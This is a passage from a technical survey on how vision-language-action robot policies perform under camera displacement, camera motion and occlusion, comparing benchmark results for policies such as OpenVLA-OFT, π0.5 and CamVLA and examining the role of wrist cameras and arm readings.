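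Cui and colleagues replayed demonstrations from the new viewpoints to check whether the policies could have failed because the camera no longer showed the objects. In 5% of the camera-axis episodes, mostly at the higher levels, an object needed for the goal was essentially never visible. But OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% on LIBERO-Goal after a 35° camera move even though every relevant object came into view, so missing objects can't explain that drop.

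Moving the wrist camera seems fairly safe at level 3, but success drops sharply at higher levels. π0.5 succeeded in 91% of episodes with a 4° twist and a 10 mm slide, 37% with 8° and 20 mm, and 19% with 15° and 30 mm. That 19% is well below the 52% it achieved after the largest move of the scene camera.

Geometry helps explain this. Sliding a camera by 20 mm shifts the apparent position of everything by 20 mm, at any distance. If the target is 15 cm away, an 8° turn can add another 21 mm. An error of this size comes during the final approach, when the gripper can tolerate it least. The pooled wrist score also understates the effect because it includes NORA, which does not use the wrist camera.

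Training on varied viewpoints helps with the scene camera. OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on LIBERO-Plus perturbations, averaged 79% on camera position, compared with 59% for the original.

### CamVLA and fixed offsets on a real robot

Li, Jiang and colleagues propose CamVLA, a system that estimates the hidden camera pose. One part of the network predicts the movement in camera coordinates, while another estimates R and τ from the same image. Multiplying the predicted movement by R gives the command for the arm. CamVLA needs calibration data for training but not when it runs.

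They trained policies on a real Franka arm with images from five camera positions, then moved three of those cameras around the robot's base by a fixed angle. They left out the wrist camera so that the policies could not use it to get around the problem. These are the success rates in percent for two base policies, π0 and GR00T N1.7, over five tasks with 60 trials per task at each angle:

| Policy | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
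|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

π0 did better with CamVLA at every angle, but it also had a higher success rate before the camera moved. At 5°, π0 kept 84% of its original success rate without CamVLA and 86% with it, so nearly all of the advantage at this angle existed before the camera moved. The difference was clearer at 15°, where π0 kept 25% without CamVLA and 37% with it, though both versions lost nearly 50 percentage points.

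Another experiment helps to separate a wrong camera pose from an unfamiliar view. In simulation, Li, Jiang and colleagues trained on views spaced around the robot and tested on views in between. The table gives success in percent on the unseen views, including a version of CamVLA that received the true camera pose:

| Spacing of training views | π0 | CamVLA, estimated pose | CamVLA, true pose |
|---|---|---|---|
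| 15° | 33.2 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| 30° | 25.5 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| 45° | 16.8 | 21.2 | 26.3 |

With the widest spacing, the success rate was only 26.3% even when the system used the true pose. The true pose gave it the correct conversion into base coordinates, so the remaining failures must have another cause. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the unfamiliar appearance of the scene. Wider spacing also meant fewer training images, which could have contributed.

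The toy model gives a further reason to doubt that a wrong direction alone causes the collapse. If each correction points 15° away from the target and K = 0.2, each plan still reduces the remaining distance to 81% of its previous value, compared with 80% for a correct direction. The hand's path curves slightly but still reaches the target if the policy replans often. On the real arm, CamVLA executes 20 actions at ten per second, so it moves for two seconds before using a new image.

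Li, Jiang and colleagues tested tolerance to direction errors by adding a random rotation to the true camera pose, redrawn at each planning step. Success in simulation fell only from 64.0% with no error to 63.3% at 1° and 58.7% at 5°. With errors of up to 12°, it was still similar to or higher than π0's 36.0% without added errors. The images stayed normal, so this tested shaky commands rather than a shaky camera. They did not run a matching test with a constant rotation error, which would have shown whether redrawing the error made a difference.

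### Tests in which the camera moves

Tests with motion during the episode are rarer. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE-WA*, created LIBERO-Dynamic, which runs the 40 LIBERO tasks with five kinds of scene-camera motion:

- Pan: the viewing angle changes slowly and smoothly.
- Orbit: the camera circles the workspace and keeps pointing at its centre.
- Zoom: the camera moves closer or further away along its line of sight.
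- View jump: the camera switches abruptly between separate viewpoints.
- Shake: the camera's position and angle vary quickly, as on an unstable mount.

Each kind of motion has 2,000 episodes spread over five difficulty levels. Every policy gets the same camera paths, none of which may turn the camera away from the workspace. The wrist camera is unaffected, and Bai and colleagues used no moving-camera data in training. They tested X-VLA and a newer policy, InternVLA-A1.5, each with and without their own method, BRIDGE-WA, which adds predictions of how the scene will change. These are the success rates in percent:

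| Policy | Pan | Orbit | Zoom | View jump | Shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 37.7 | 38.4 | 27.5 | 21.3 | 47.0 |
| X-VLA with BRIDGE-WA | 81.7 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 79.2 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 with BRIDGE-WA | 93.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

Shaking was the least harmful motion for both original policies, as the toy model would suggest. But this is weak evidence, because the five motions have no common scale of severity. Bai and colleagues define the levels by increasing size and speed, and give the exact values in the benchmark's files. If the shaking covers a smaller range of angles than the jumps, that alone could explain the difference.

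Shaking still appears to have cut X-VLA's success rate by about half, from the 97.6% that Cui and colleagues measured without any perturbation. None of the motions affected InternVLA-A1.5 much. A policy's general sensitivity to the scene camera seems to matter much more here than the type of motion.

The timing of the motion also affects what the test measures. Bai and colleagues stretch each camera path over the maximum length of the episode, so a policy that finishes in half that time encounters only the first half of the path. For gradual motions such as a pan, slower policies may therefore face larger changes of view.

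*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 80 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot in furnished rooms, provides the clearest example of frame-by-frame jitter. Its "Pixel Shift (jitter)" moves each frame by a new random whole number of pixels, up to 5. For the example camera above, the largest shift would correspond to 16 mm at 1 m. Because the jitter moves the finished image, the gripper and the target shift together, with no blur or change of perspective.

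Li, Eret and colleagues tested π0.5 under this jitter on 12 of the tasks, some of them with clutter. Its success rate rose by 5 percentage points from a baseline of 65%. They suggest that the rise may be due to chance variation between evaluations, or that the changing image may make the policy realign the arm with the target throughout the episode.

Chance is the simpler explanation. If each task was run for the benchmark's usual 40 episodes, each score would be based on 480 episodes, and the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points. Success also rose slightly under blur and changed lighting, which would not prompt the same realignment. A baseline that was slightly low by chance would explain all three increases. The result suggests that small, rapidly changing shifts do little harm to π0.5, but it is not good evidence that they help.

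RoboPRO has no version that draws one camera shift and keeps it for the whole episode. Such a version would directly test the prediction that a constant offset does more harm than jitter of the same size. LIBERO-Dynamic doesn't provide this comparison either, because its motions differ in more than their timing.

RoboPRO uses "jitter" accurately, but some claims about moving cameras rest on tests with fixed offsets. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe drifting and handheld cameras, and they include pictures of CamVLA working while a person moves the camera, but they give no success rate for this demonstration. All their measured results for real cameras come from tests with fixed offsets of 0° to 15°, which can't measure how a policy reacts when the view changes between plans.

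*Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports another test, "randomly rotating the agent-view camera at test time", in which the agent-view camera is the scene camera. This could mean that the camera was set to a new fixed angle for each trial or that it turned during the trial. On two real-robot tasks, the Pix2Act policy was unaffected, while Diffusion Policy, an established imitation-learning method, failed completely. Diffusion Policy had succeeded in 55% and 50% of trials under normal conditions.

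Pix2Act's result is weak evidence about tolerance to camera movement, because the policy barely depends on the scene camera. It plans the gripper's path in the images from two cameras mounted beside the gripper. In simulation, removing the scene camera reduced its average success over four tasks only from 69.3% to 66.5%.

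## Occlusion of objects, goals and the robot itself

Occlusion can hide the target, its destination or the robot's arm, whereas a displaced camera usually still shows the target, but at a different spot in the image. Results don't transfer easily between masks drawn on the image and real objects that block the view.

### Masks and two measures of severity

Xie and colleagues draw four kinds of mask:

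- Random occlusion covers one square at a random position.
- Structured occlusion covers several rectangular blocks, which imitate arm links or fixed obstacles. At higher severity the blocks are larger and more numerous.
- Random erasing overwrites one random square with a constant value.
- A noise patch fills one square with random pixel values.

They measure severity as the share of the image that the mask covers, |O|/|Ω|, where O is the set of covered pixels and Ω is the set of all pixels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, measure the share of the target that is hidden:

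S = (A_full − A_visible)/A_full

Here A_full is the number of pixels that the target occupies in the unobstructed scene, and A_visible is the number that remain visible.

Masks with the same coverage can give an S of 0% or 100%, depending on where they land. In a 256 × 256 pixel image, a square mask with 10% coverage is about 81 pixels wide. Suppose the target is a bowl that fills a 40 × 40 pixel block in the middle. If the mask covers the whole bowl, S = (1,600 − 0)/1,600 = 100%. If it lands in a corner, S = (1,600 − 1,600)/1,600 = 0%.

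If every position within the image is equally likely, the square hides the whole bowl about 6% of the time and misses it entirely about 54% of the time. The target is therefore fully visible in most episodes that go into an average over random masks. A box placed exactly in front of the bowl would hide all of it while covering only 2.4% of the image.

The effect of a mask also depends on how often it changes, as with camera jitter. If the experimenter redraws the mask for every frame, a policy that plans often will soon get a clear view of the bowl, whereas a fixed mask can hide it for the whole episode. Xie and colleagues' definitions of their masks fit either version. In their tests, none of the four masks lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than 4 percentage points, but this is weak evidence of how it would cope with a hidden target.

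### How LIBERO-Occ hides things

A mask exists only in the image, so it can cover the gripper even when the gripper is nearer to the camera than the target, and the arm can't collide with it. A real occluder blocks the view from only one direction, so a second camera may still capture what it hides. It can also obstruct the arm, which may change the correct action.

Li, Zhang and colleagues built LIBERO-Occ to keep that last problem under control. Their program adds an object to an ordinary LIBERO scene in five steps:

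1. It reads the task file to find what the robot must move and where it must put it. Either or both can be the target of the occlusion.
2. It draws a line from the scene camera to the target and places an object from the LIBERO library on that line. It leaves out objects that could be confused with those in the task.
3. It renders the scene with and without the new object, and rejects the placement if the object hides too little of the target or nearly all of it.
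4. It rejects the placement if the new object collides with anything already there.
5. It replays the original demonstration and keeps the scene only if the task still succeeds.

The replay in step 5 shows that the recorded movements still work, so at least one correct solution is unchanged, but it checks only the demonstrator's path. A policy that approaches from a slightly different direction could hit the occluder, and the benchmark would count this as a failure under occlusion.

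The result is 2,000 test scenes, from 50 starting states for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks:

| What is hidden | Light | Medium | Heavy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to be moved | 257 | 412 | 231 | 900 |
| Destination | 186 | 338 | 226 | 750 |
| Both | 57 | 250 | 43 | 350 |
| All scenes | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |

The severity labels are relative to each suite. The quarter of scenes with the least of the target hidden counts as light, and the quarter with the most hidden counts as heavy. On LIBERO-Spatial, "light" goes up to 60% of the target hidden, and "heavy" starts at 89%. On LIBERO-Goal, the limits are 37% and 82%. A scene with half the target hidden is therefore light on LIBERO-Spatial but medium on LIBERO-Goal.

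### Success with the scene camera alone

In the main tests, Li, Zhang and colleagues gave each policy only the scene camera's image. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95.75% on ordinary LIBERO to 47.95% on LIBERO-Occ, and π0.5 fell from 90.00% to 40.55%. The table gives rounded success rates in percent, including those for UniVLA, a policy that handles images, text and actions as one sequence of tokens:

| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO | LIBERO-Occ | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
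|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 41 | 29 | 67 | 13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 48 | 35 | 78 | 17 |
| π0 | 89 | 49 | 41 | 71 | 25 |
| π0.5 | 90 | 41 | 30 | 68 | 10 |
| UniVLA | 88 | 57 | 48 | 82 | 28 |

The policies do well on ordinary LIBERO with the same single camera, so the lack of a wrist view alone can't explain the losses. Success on ordinary scenes is also a poor predictor of success under occlusion. UniVLA scores lowest of these policies on ordinary scenes but highest under occlusion.

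Hiding the object to be moved does much more harm than hiding its destination. The occlusion counts as heavy in 30% of the scenes with a hidden destination and 26% of those with a hidden object, so severity doesn't explain the difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues point to the precision each action needs. A grasp can fail if the gripper is a centimetre off, while placing an object in a basket or on a plate leaves more room for error.

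The policies may also be able to estimate the destination's position without seeing it. The 50 starting states of a LIBERO task differ only slightly, so a policy can learn from the demonstrations roughly where the plate usually is. This estimate may be accurate enough for putting an object down but too rough for grasping one. However, the scores pool all four suites, so part of the gap could come from easier tasks in the group with hidden destinations.

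Success generally falls as more of the target is hidden. On LIBERO-Object, most policies succeed far less often under heavy occlusion than under light occlusion, and on LIBERO-Goal several almost always fail under heavy occlusion. The longer tasks in LIBERO-Long are the hardest, with OpenVLA-OFT succeeding in 23% of occluded episodes and π0.5 in 19%.

The added object could also lower success because it is unfamiliar clutter. A good control would put the same object beside the target instead of in front of it, but LIBERO-Occ compares occluded scenes only with the originals. Still, hiding more of the target lowers success further, and adding a real wrist view raises it considerably even with the occluder in place, which suggests that much of the loss comes from missing visual information.

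### Generating the missing view

As a remedy, Li, Zhang and colleagues propose Viewpoint Imagination (VIM). The policy first generates the picture that a wrist camera would probably show, then chooses its actions from both the real and the generated picture. If o is the scene image, ℓ the instruction, ô the generated view and a the actions, the model factorises as

p(ô, a | o, ℓ) = p(ô | o, ℓ) · p(a | o, ô, ℓ)

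The network first learns to generate the wrist image from the scene image and the instruction. It then learns to predict actions while still being trained to generate the wrist image. Training requires recordings from a real wrist camera, but the robot doesn't need one afterwards.

VIM, which is built on UniVLA's world model, reached 65.05% success on LIBERO-Occ, about 8 points more than UniVLA. Replacing the generated view with the real one raised success to 74.00%, so the generated view gave about half the improvement over UniVLA that the real view did. The gap between the generated and real views was widest on LIBERO-Long, where success was 25% with the generated view and 40% with the real one.

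In a smaller test, with 100 episodes per suite, the pictures VIM generated also helped another policy, UniVLA, without the rest of the VIM system. UniVLA scored 55% without a second view and 62% with the generated pictures, while the full VIM system scored 65%.

A generated picture can't contain any new observation of the scene, because the network computes it from o and ℓ. Two scenes that look identical to the scene camera therefore lead to the same range of generated pictures, even if the bowl is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The picture can still help by combining the visible part of the target with what the model learned in training about how scenes are usually arranged. LIBERO-Occ suits this approach because step 3 removes scenes in which almost nothing of the target is visible. Li, Zhang and colleagues expect the generated view to be less accurate when the scene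 image contains very little evidence, especially if both the object and its destination are hidden.

The ablations show how much VIM depends on its training procedure. Success was only 36% without the first stage, and zero without practice at generating views in the second. In the latter case, the network mixed text and special tokens into its pictures, which made them invalid and disrupted the action prediction that followed, so the zero doesn't measure how much the generated view contributes.

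*AWAM* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates several views instead of one. The system builds a rough 3D model of the visible surfaces from scene and wrist camera images, depth measurements and camera calibration. It then predicts a path for a virtual camera, based on how real wrist cameras moved in demonstrations, and renders the 3D model from points along that path. A generative model fills in areas that neither real camera saw. The resulting views are stored as a fixed memory, which the policy uses alongside live images.

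AWAM scored 75.9% on LIBERO-Occ, compared with 70.0% for π0 and 74.0% for VIM with its real wrist view. With 2,000 episodes per policy, the lead over VIM could be due to chance. Removing the memory lowered AWAM's score by 11.5 points, and replacing the learned camera path with sampled viewpoints lowered it by 5.7. On LIBERO-Long, AWAM scored 41.0%, below Fast-WAM, another policy that uses a world model, which scored 44.2%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the memory goes out of date on LIBERO-Long because the system builds it once at the start and doesn't update it after objects move.

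### Painting out the target, the gripper and the arm

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) also use masks, but replace only the pixels of the target, the gripper or the whole robot, which they locate using the simulator's scene data. For policies with several cameras, they mask the same things in every view, so that a wrist camera can't show what is hidden from the scene camera.

They also vary the fill. A background fill paints the region in the colour of its surroundings. A black fill turns it into a silhouette, and a mosaic fill reduces it to coarse blocks. These are the success rates in percent on LIBERO-Object:

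| Region and fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 95.6 | 70.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Target, background | 13.0 | 0.3 | 57.0 | 94.2 |
| Target, black | 61.6 | 55.7 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
| Target, mosaic | 74.0 | 59.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Gripper, background | 3.2 | 1.0 | 94.2 | 95.6 |
| Gripper, black | 97.4 | 72.0 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Gripper, mosaic | 79.4 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
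| Whole robot, background | 26.4 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 63.2 |
| Whole robot, black | 93.6 | 4.0 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| Whole robot, mosaic | 74.6 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 |

When the target is masked, background fill does the most harm and mosaic the least for all four policies. π0.5 did worse on LIBERO-Spatial than on LIBERO-Object under every fill. On LIBERO-Spatial, it scored 7.8% with background, 23.0% with black and 50.2% with mosaic, compared with 95.8% without a mask.

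Blacking out the whole robot barely affected π0.5 on the shorter tasks of LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial, but it cut success on LIBERO-Long from 75.0% to 30.2%. OpenVLA, which can locate the arm only from the scene image, never exceeded 8% success on any suite when the robot was masked, whatever the fill. OpenVLA-OFT, which received arm readings in these tests, lost at most 4 percentage points on LIBERO-Object when the robot was masked.

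### Why the fill matters

The fills remove different information. A black silhouette hides the colour and texture of a ketchup bottle but still shows its position and shape. It also makes the target easy to identify, because only the target turns black. A mosaic keeps the position and some of the colour. Only the background fill removes most of the evidence of where the object is.

The background fill also gives the policy false information. Painting out a bowl makes the table look empty, which is evidence that no bowl is there, so stopping is a sensible response. A cereal box in front of the bowl would hide it but leave open what is behind the box.

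Every mask also adds something to the image, and none of the training images contained a black bottle or a gripper made of coarse blocks. A policy may therefore fail because the patch looks strange, even if it still has the information it needs. The gripper results show this most clearly. OpenVLA succeeded in 72% of episodes with the black gripper and in under 4% with the mosaic one. Lost information can't explain that difference, because a mosaic preserves at least as much of the gripper as a black silhouette does.

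The scores for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object are similarly odd. It scored 3.2% with only the gripper painted out, but 26.4% with the whole robot painted out, gripper included. Perhaps seeing an arm without a gripper disrupts the policy more than seeing no arm. On the other three suites, however, painting out the whole robot lowered scores more than painting out the gripper alone.

A single fill therefore can't show how much a policy depends on an object. If success falls with the background fill but stays high with black and mosaic, the policy probably depends more on the object's position than on its appearance. If success falls with only one of the other fills, that fill's appearance is a likely cause. Covering an irrelevant region of the same size with the same fill would help separate the effect of the fill from the effect of hiding the object.

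A high score can also mislead. X-VLA still succeeded in 94.2% of episodes on LIBERO-Object with the target painted out of every view. Painting it out may have left traces, such as a shadow or a slightly wrong colour. The starting positions also vary so little that X-VLA may have learned where to reach from the instruction and the rest of the scene. It kept 91% when Shi and colleagues blacked out everything except the task objects and the robot, so either source of information seems to have been enough.

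The same policy did much worse on Simpler, another simulated benchmark, where painting out the target cut its success from 79% to 27%. Its score on LIBERO-Object therefore doesn't show a general ability to find hidden objects.

### Real objects with a quarter of the target hidden

*Mind-VLA* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested occlusion on a real arm with a scene camera and a wrist camera. A physical occluder hid about 25% of the target. The tasks were to pick up a banana, pick up a potato and close a drawer, with 30 trials of each per condition.

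Mind-VLA teaches a policy the full shape of the object named in the instruction. During training, other models find that object in the recordings, reconstruct it in 3D and render it from three standard directions. The policy learns to predict a compressed version of these views from its ordinary camera images. A further training objective pulls its internal features towards those that VGGT, a network for 3D geometry, computes from the same views. The extra models are used only during training and don't run on the robot.

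The comparison includes a control with the same architecture and losses, except that its VGGT features describe the whole scene instead of the target. OpenVLA and an earlier policy called Seer serve as outside references. These are the success rates in percent, with the normal setting before the arrow and the occluded one after it:

| Task | OpenVLA | Seer | Whole-scene control | Mind-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
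| Pick up banana | 33 → 3 | 43 → 23 | 63 → 27 | 70 → 57 |
| Pick up potato | 10 → 7 | 30 → 13 | 37 → 20 | 57 → 43 |
| Close drawer | 40 → 10 | 63 → 30 | 70 → 37 | 73 → 63 |
| Average | 28 → 7 | 45 → 22 | 57 → 28 | 67 → 54 |

Mind-VLA's 26-point lead over the control under occlusion is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that it tolerates occlusion better is weaker, because it already led by 10 points in normal trials. Mind-VLA lost 13 points under occlusion and the control lost 29. With 90 trials per average, the standard error of the 16-point difference between those losses is about 10 points.

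The success rates of OpenVLA, Seer and the control fell by half or more when only a quarter of the target was hidden, which is less than in most LIBERO-Occ scenes. This may be partly due to the scoring, because Ding and colleagues counted any contact between the arm and the occluder as a failure. A policy could locate the banana perfectly and still fail by brushing the occluder. The success rates don't separate such collisions from missed grasps. Results at "25% hidden" therefore can't be compared across experiments without knowing how else the occluder affected the task.

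### Why invariance can't replace missing evidence

Training a policy to respond to an altered image as it does to the original is a good remedy for lighting changes, but fully achieving this would be harmful when the target is hidden. Let φ(o) be the features that a policy extracts from an image o, and let δ be a mask. Perfect invariance means φ(δ(o)) = φ(o) for every image.

Now take the earlier example, in which a bowl is on the left in state s and on the right in state s′, and the mask covers both places. The masked images are identical, so

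φ(O(s)) = φ(δ(O(s))) = φ(δ(O(s′))) = φ(O(s′))

The two unmasked images also have the same features. A policy that is perfectly invariant to this mask therefore can't distinguish a bowl on the left from one on the right, even when the bowl is in full view. If the bowl is equally likely to be in either place, such a policy succeeds at most half the time with or without the mask. A policy without this invariance could reach 100% without the mask and 50% with it.

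Partial occlusion is less restrictive. As long as the visible part shows where the target is, masked images of different target positions still differ, and a policy can learn to act on what remains visible. Mind-VLA's trials were of this kind, with three quarters of the target in view. When the visible part no longer shows where the target is, the policy needs information from another source.

Memory helps if the target was visible earlier, for example before the arm moved in front of it. It helps much less in LIBERO-Occ, where the occluder is in place from the first frame. A second camera provides new evidence if the occluder doesn't block its view.

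A robot can also move to get a better view. *EgoReveal* (2026) describes a system with one arm for the camera and another for grasping. The camera arm moves sideways until the camera can see past the occluder, and then the other arm reaches for the object. The policy learned from demonstrations with three occluders and was tested on two new ones. The experiments score the two phases separately. The viewing phase succeeds only if the target is completely unobstructed when the robot switches to grasping, so dropping the object afterwards doesn't count as a viewing failure.

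The remaining option is to infer what is hidden from what usually happens, as VIM does when it generates views. This works better when scenes are more predictable. If the bowl is on the left in 90% of scenes, a policy that always reaches left can succeed up to 90% of the time without seeing the bowl, but it fails whenever the bowl is on the right.

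## How a wrist camera and arm readings change the result

Many policies use a wrist camera and proprioception as well as the scene camera. A test that moves or covers the scene camera usually leaves the other two inputs unchanged, so a high score can mean either that the policy handles the altered view or that it can do the task without the scene camera.

### Why moving the scene camera leaves the wrist view usable

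Turning the scene camera changes the rotation R in its conversion to base coordinates, but the wrist camera has a separate conversion. If the target lies at an offset of Δp_w from the gripper in the wrist camera's coordinates, the movement in base coordinates is

Δp_b = H·M·Δp_w

where M is the fixed rotation between the wrist camera and the hand, and H is the hand's current orientation relative to the base. Neither depends on the scene camera. M stays as it was in training, and the policy can get H from the arm readings.

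A policy that uses a wrist camera and arm readings can finish a grasp correctly after someone knocks the scene camera's tripod. It may still need the scene camera to find objects that the wrist camera can't see.

### One camera or two on LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues compared the usual OpenVLA-OFT with a version that has only the scene camera. These are the success rates in percent, measured before they filtered the test variants:

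| Change | Scene and wrist cameras | Scene camera only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 |
| Background texture | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 |

The wrist camera matters most when the test moves only the scene camera. On the final, filtered benchmark, the gap for camera changes was similar, at 56.4% versus 10.4%.

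The version without a wrist camera did better when the arm started in an unusual pose. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so an unusual pose changes its view too. Fei and colleagues trained the one-camera version themselves and took the other from its developers, so differences in training could also explain a gap of this size.

The effect of lighting is harder to explain because a lamp changes both the scene and wrist views. Fei and colleagues suggest that the wrist camera's close-up view stays relatively stable, and they cite the losses of policies that have only a scene camera, such as OpenVLA, which fell from 76.5% to 4.4%. However, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with only a scene camera still scored 68.2%, so most of OpenVLA's loss must have another cause, perhaps its training recipe.

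The paper describes sensor noise only as distortion of the "input images", which could mean one camera or both. If the wrist image stayed sharp, the 25-point lead is weak evidence of how well the policy handles blur.

A wrist camera doesn't guarantee a good score. π0 uses one, but its success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% under camera changes. Something specific to that evaluation may have contributed to the drop, because Cui and colleagues tested the same released version of π0 and measured average success rates of 57.5% over camera moves of 5° to 50° and 70.1% over turns of 2° to 25°.

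### Blacking out one camera

Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. When they blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera, leaving the wrist camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, using Cosmos Policy on the camera variants of LIBERO-Plus with 1,200 episodes per condition. The policy succeeded in 80.5% of episodes with both cameras on, 66.6% with the scene camera black and 0.2% with the wrist camera black. It could therefore complete two-thirds of the episodes without the scene camera, which is the one the benchmark moves.

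The policy scored 66.6% without the scene camera and 80.5% with the camera moved, so the moved camera added about 14 points. On ordinary tasks, the policy scores 98.5%, so an unmoved camera would add roughly 32 points. Although 80.5% looks good, this estimate suggests that moving the camera removed more than half of its usual contribution.

This also helps to explain Cosmos Policy's results on LIBERO-RIG, where its success rate levelled off at 66% to 68% once the scene camera had moved by 20° or more. Its success rate is about the same when the scene camera's image is black, so it was probably relying on the wrist view by then.

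The 0.2% success rate with the wrist camera black is harder to interpret. Huang, Wei and colleagues point out that although success without an input proves the policy can do without it, failure may be a reaction to the unfamiliar black image. Retraining with only the scene camera is a fairer test of what that camera can support. A version of Cosmos Policy that they trained this way succeeded on 93.2% of ordinary tasks. In a smaller test on ordinary tasks, the original version succeeded in 37 of 180 episodes (21%) with its wrist camera masked. The scene view contains enough information for most of these tasks, but the policy trained with both cameras had not learned to work from it alone.

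The version retrained without a wrist camera was also far more sensitive to camera changes, losing 67.2 points on LIBERO-Plus compared with 19.0 for the version with one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist camera in both training and testing to measure tolerance of scene-camera changes directly, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus scores.

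The value of a wrist camera also depends on what the other camera can see. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that can turn their head camera, includes policies retrained without wrist cameras. When the other camera was fixed, removing the wrist cameras lowered Diffusion Policy's score on one picking task from 33.3% to 19.8%. With a movable head camera, it scored 47.9% with the wrist cameras and 49.0% without them. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

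### When the wrist view is misleading

The wrist camera can also be the source of the error. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) reports that 49 policies lost an average of 56.2 percentage points when the experimenters masked the wrist camera, and 33.3 points when the wrist view showed the target 10 cm out of place. The second result is stronger evidence that the policies use the position of objects in the wrist view, because a black frame can't explain the drop.

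An ordinary object near the wrist camera can also mislead a policy. *PERTURBOT* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an object would divert a real robot from the object named in the instruction. A fine-tuned π0.5 failed in 68% of 50 trials. After training with distracting objects edited into the wrist images, it failed in 36%. A control trained with noise and missing inputs still failed in 60%, so the main problem was probably the nearby object rather than a general sensitivity to altered images.

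Policies differ in which camera they depend on. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes tests in which one camera delivers outdated images or none at all. Most of the policies were more sensitive to changes in the wrist view, but LaWAM depended more on the scene camera.

### The second view under occlusion

Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each policy gained from a real wrist view. The gain was 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points on ordinary scenes and 22.1 to 45.5 points under occlusion, where the wrist view may show what the added object in LIBERO-Occ hides from the scene camera.

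Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect. With the scene camera alone, the policies succeed in 88% to 96% of ordinary episodes, so a second view can add at most 4 to 12 percentage points. Under occlusion, they succeed in 41% to 57%, which leaves 43 to 59 points to gain. The wrist view may therefore prevent a similar share of failures in both settings, even though it prevents many more under occlusion.

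The larger gap, which Li, Zhang and colleagues describe as a "hidden dependence" on the second view, shows how useful that view is. It doesn't show that the policies use the scene camera badly, because even an ideal policy would do better with a camera that can see around the obstacle.

### Zeroed arm readings

Like a wrist camera, proprioception stays correct in most visual stress tests. Two studies of what happens when it doesn't appear to disagree.

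Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIEWPACT*, set the arm readings to zero on LIBERO. They tested π0.5 and three smaller policies: ACT, which predicts action chunks with a transformer, and two versions of Diffusion Policy with different networks (DP-UNet and DP-DiT). For the smaller policies, they zeroed the seven joint readings and the three coordinates of the hand's position. They also retrained these policies without any arm readings. These are the success rates in percent:

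| Policy | Normal readings | Readings zeroed at test time | Retrained without readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.6 | 96.5 | not tested |
| ACT | 64.6 | 19.3 | 67.8 |
| DP-UNet | 65.1 | 1.6 | 50.5 |
| DP-DiT | 52.7 | 0.9 | 45.0 |

As with the wrist camera, a trained policy can depend heavily on arm readings even when the task doesn't require them. ACT lost 45 points without the readings, but after retraining without them it did slightly better than it originally had. The two diffusion policies regained only about four-fifths of their losses after retraining, so the readings helped them somewhat.

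How much arm readings help may depend on the quality of the visual features. A version of DP-DiT with DINO, a pretrained image encoder, scored 68.6% when trained with arm readings and 68.0% without them. Tu and colleagues also trained a policy to tolerate new viewpoints using camera images and no arm readings.

### Noisy arm readings

Cui and colleagues added random errors to the hand pose that the policy receives. At the middle severity, with a standard deviation of 10 mm and 2°, success was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% without the errors. The motor controller still received the true pose in this test. Noise in the controller's own estimate did much more harm.

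The pooled result slightly understates the effect because two of the eight policies, NORA and MolmoAct, do not use the arm state and so could not be affected. At the highest severity, 50 mm and 8°, the six policies that do receive it lost 4.7 points on average. Most of that came from X-VLA, which fell from 97.6% to 77.7%. Cui and colleagues explain that X-VLA bases its absolute position commands on the reported position. π0 lost 4.0 points, and none of the other four lost more than 2.

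### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments altered the arm readings in different ways and tested different policies. Noise that averages zero partly cancels out over successive plans, much like camera jitter. Zeroed readings stay the same while the arm moves, so they give the policy no information about the arm's progress. Noise should therefore do less harm than zeroing to any policy that relies on the readings.

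That is only part of the explanation. Cui and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT completely random readings and, in a separate test, frozen ones, and its success rate on LIBERO-Spatial stayed at 97.0%. Frozen readings are about as uninformative as zeros, so OpenVLA-OFT must depend much less on its readings than ACT or the diffusion policies do.

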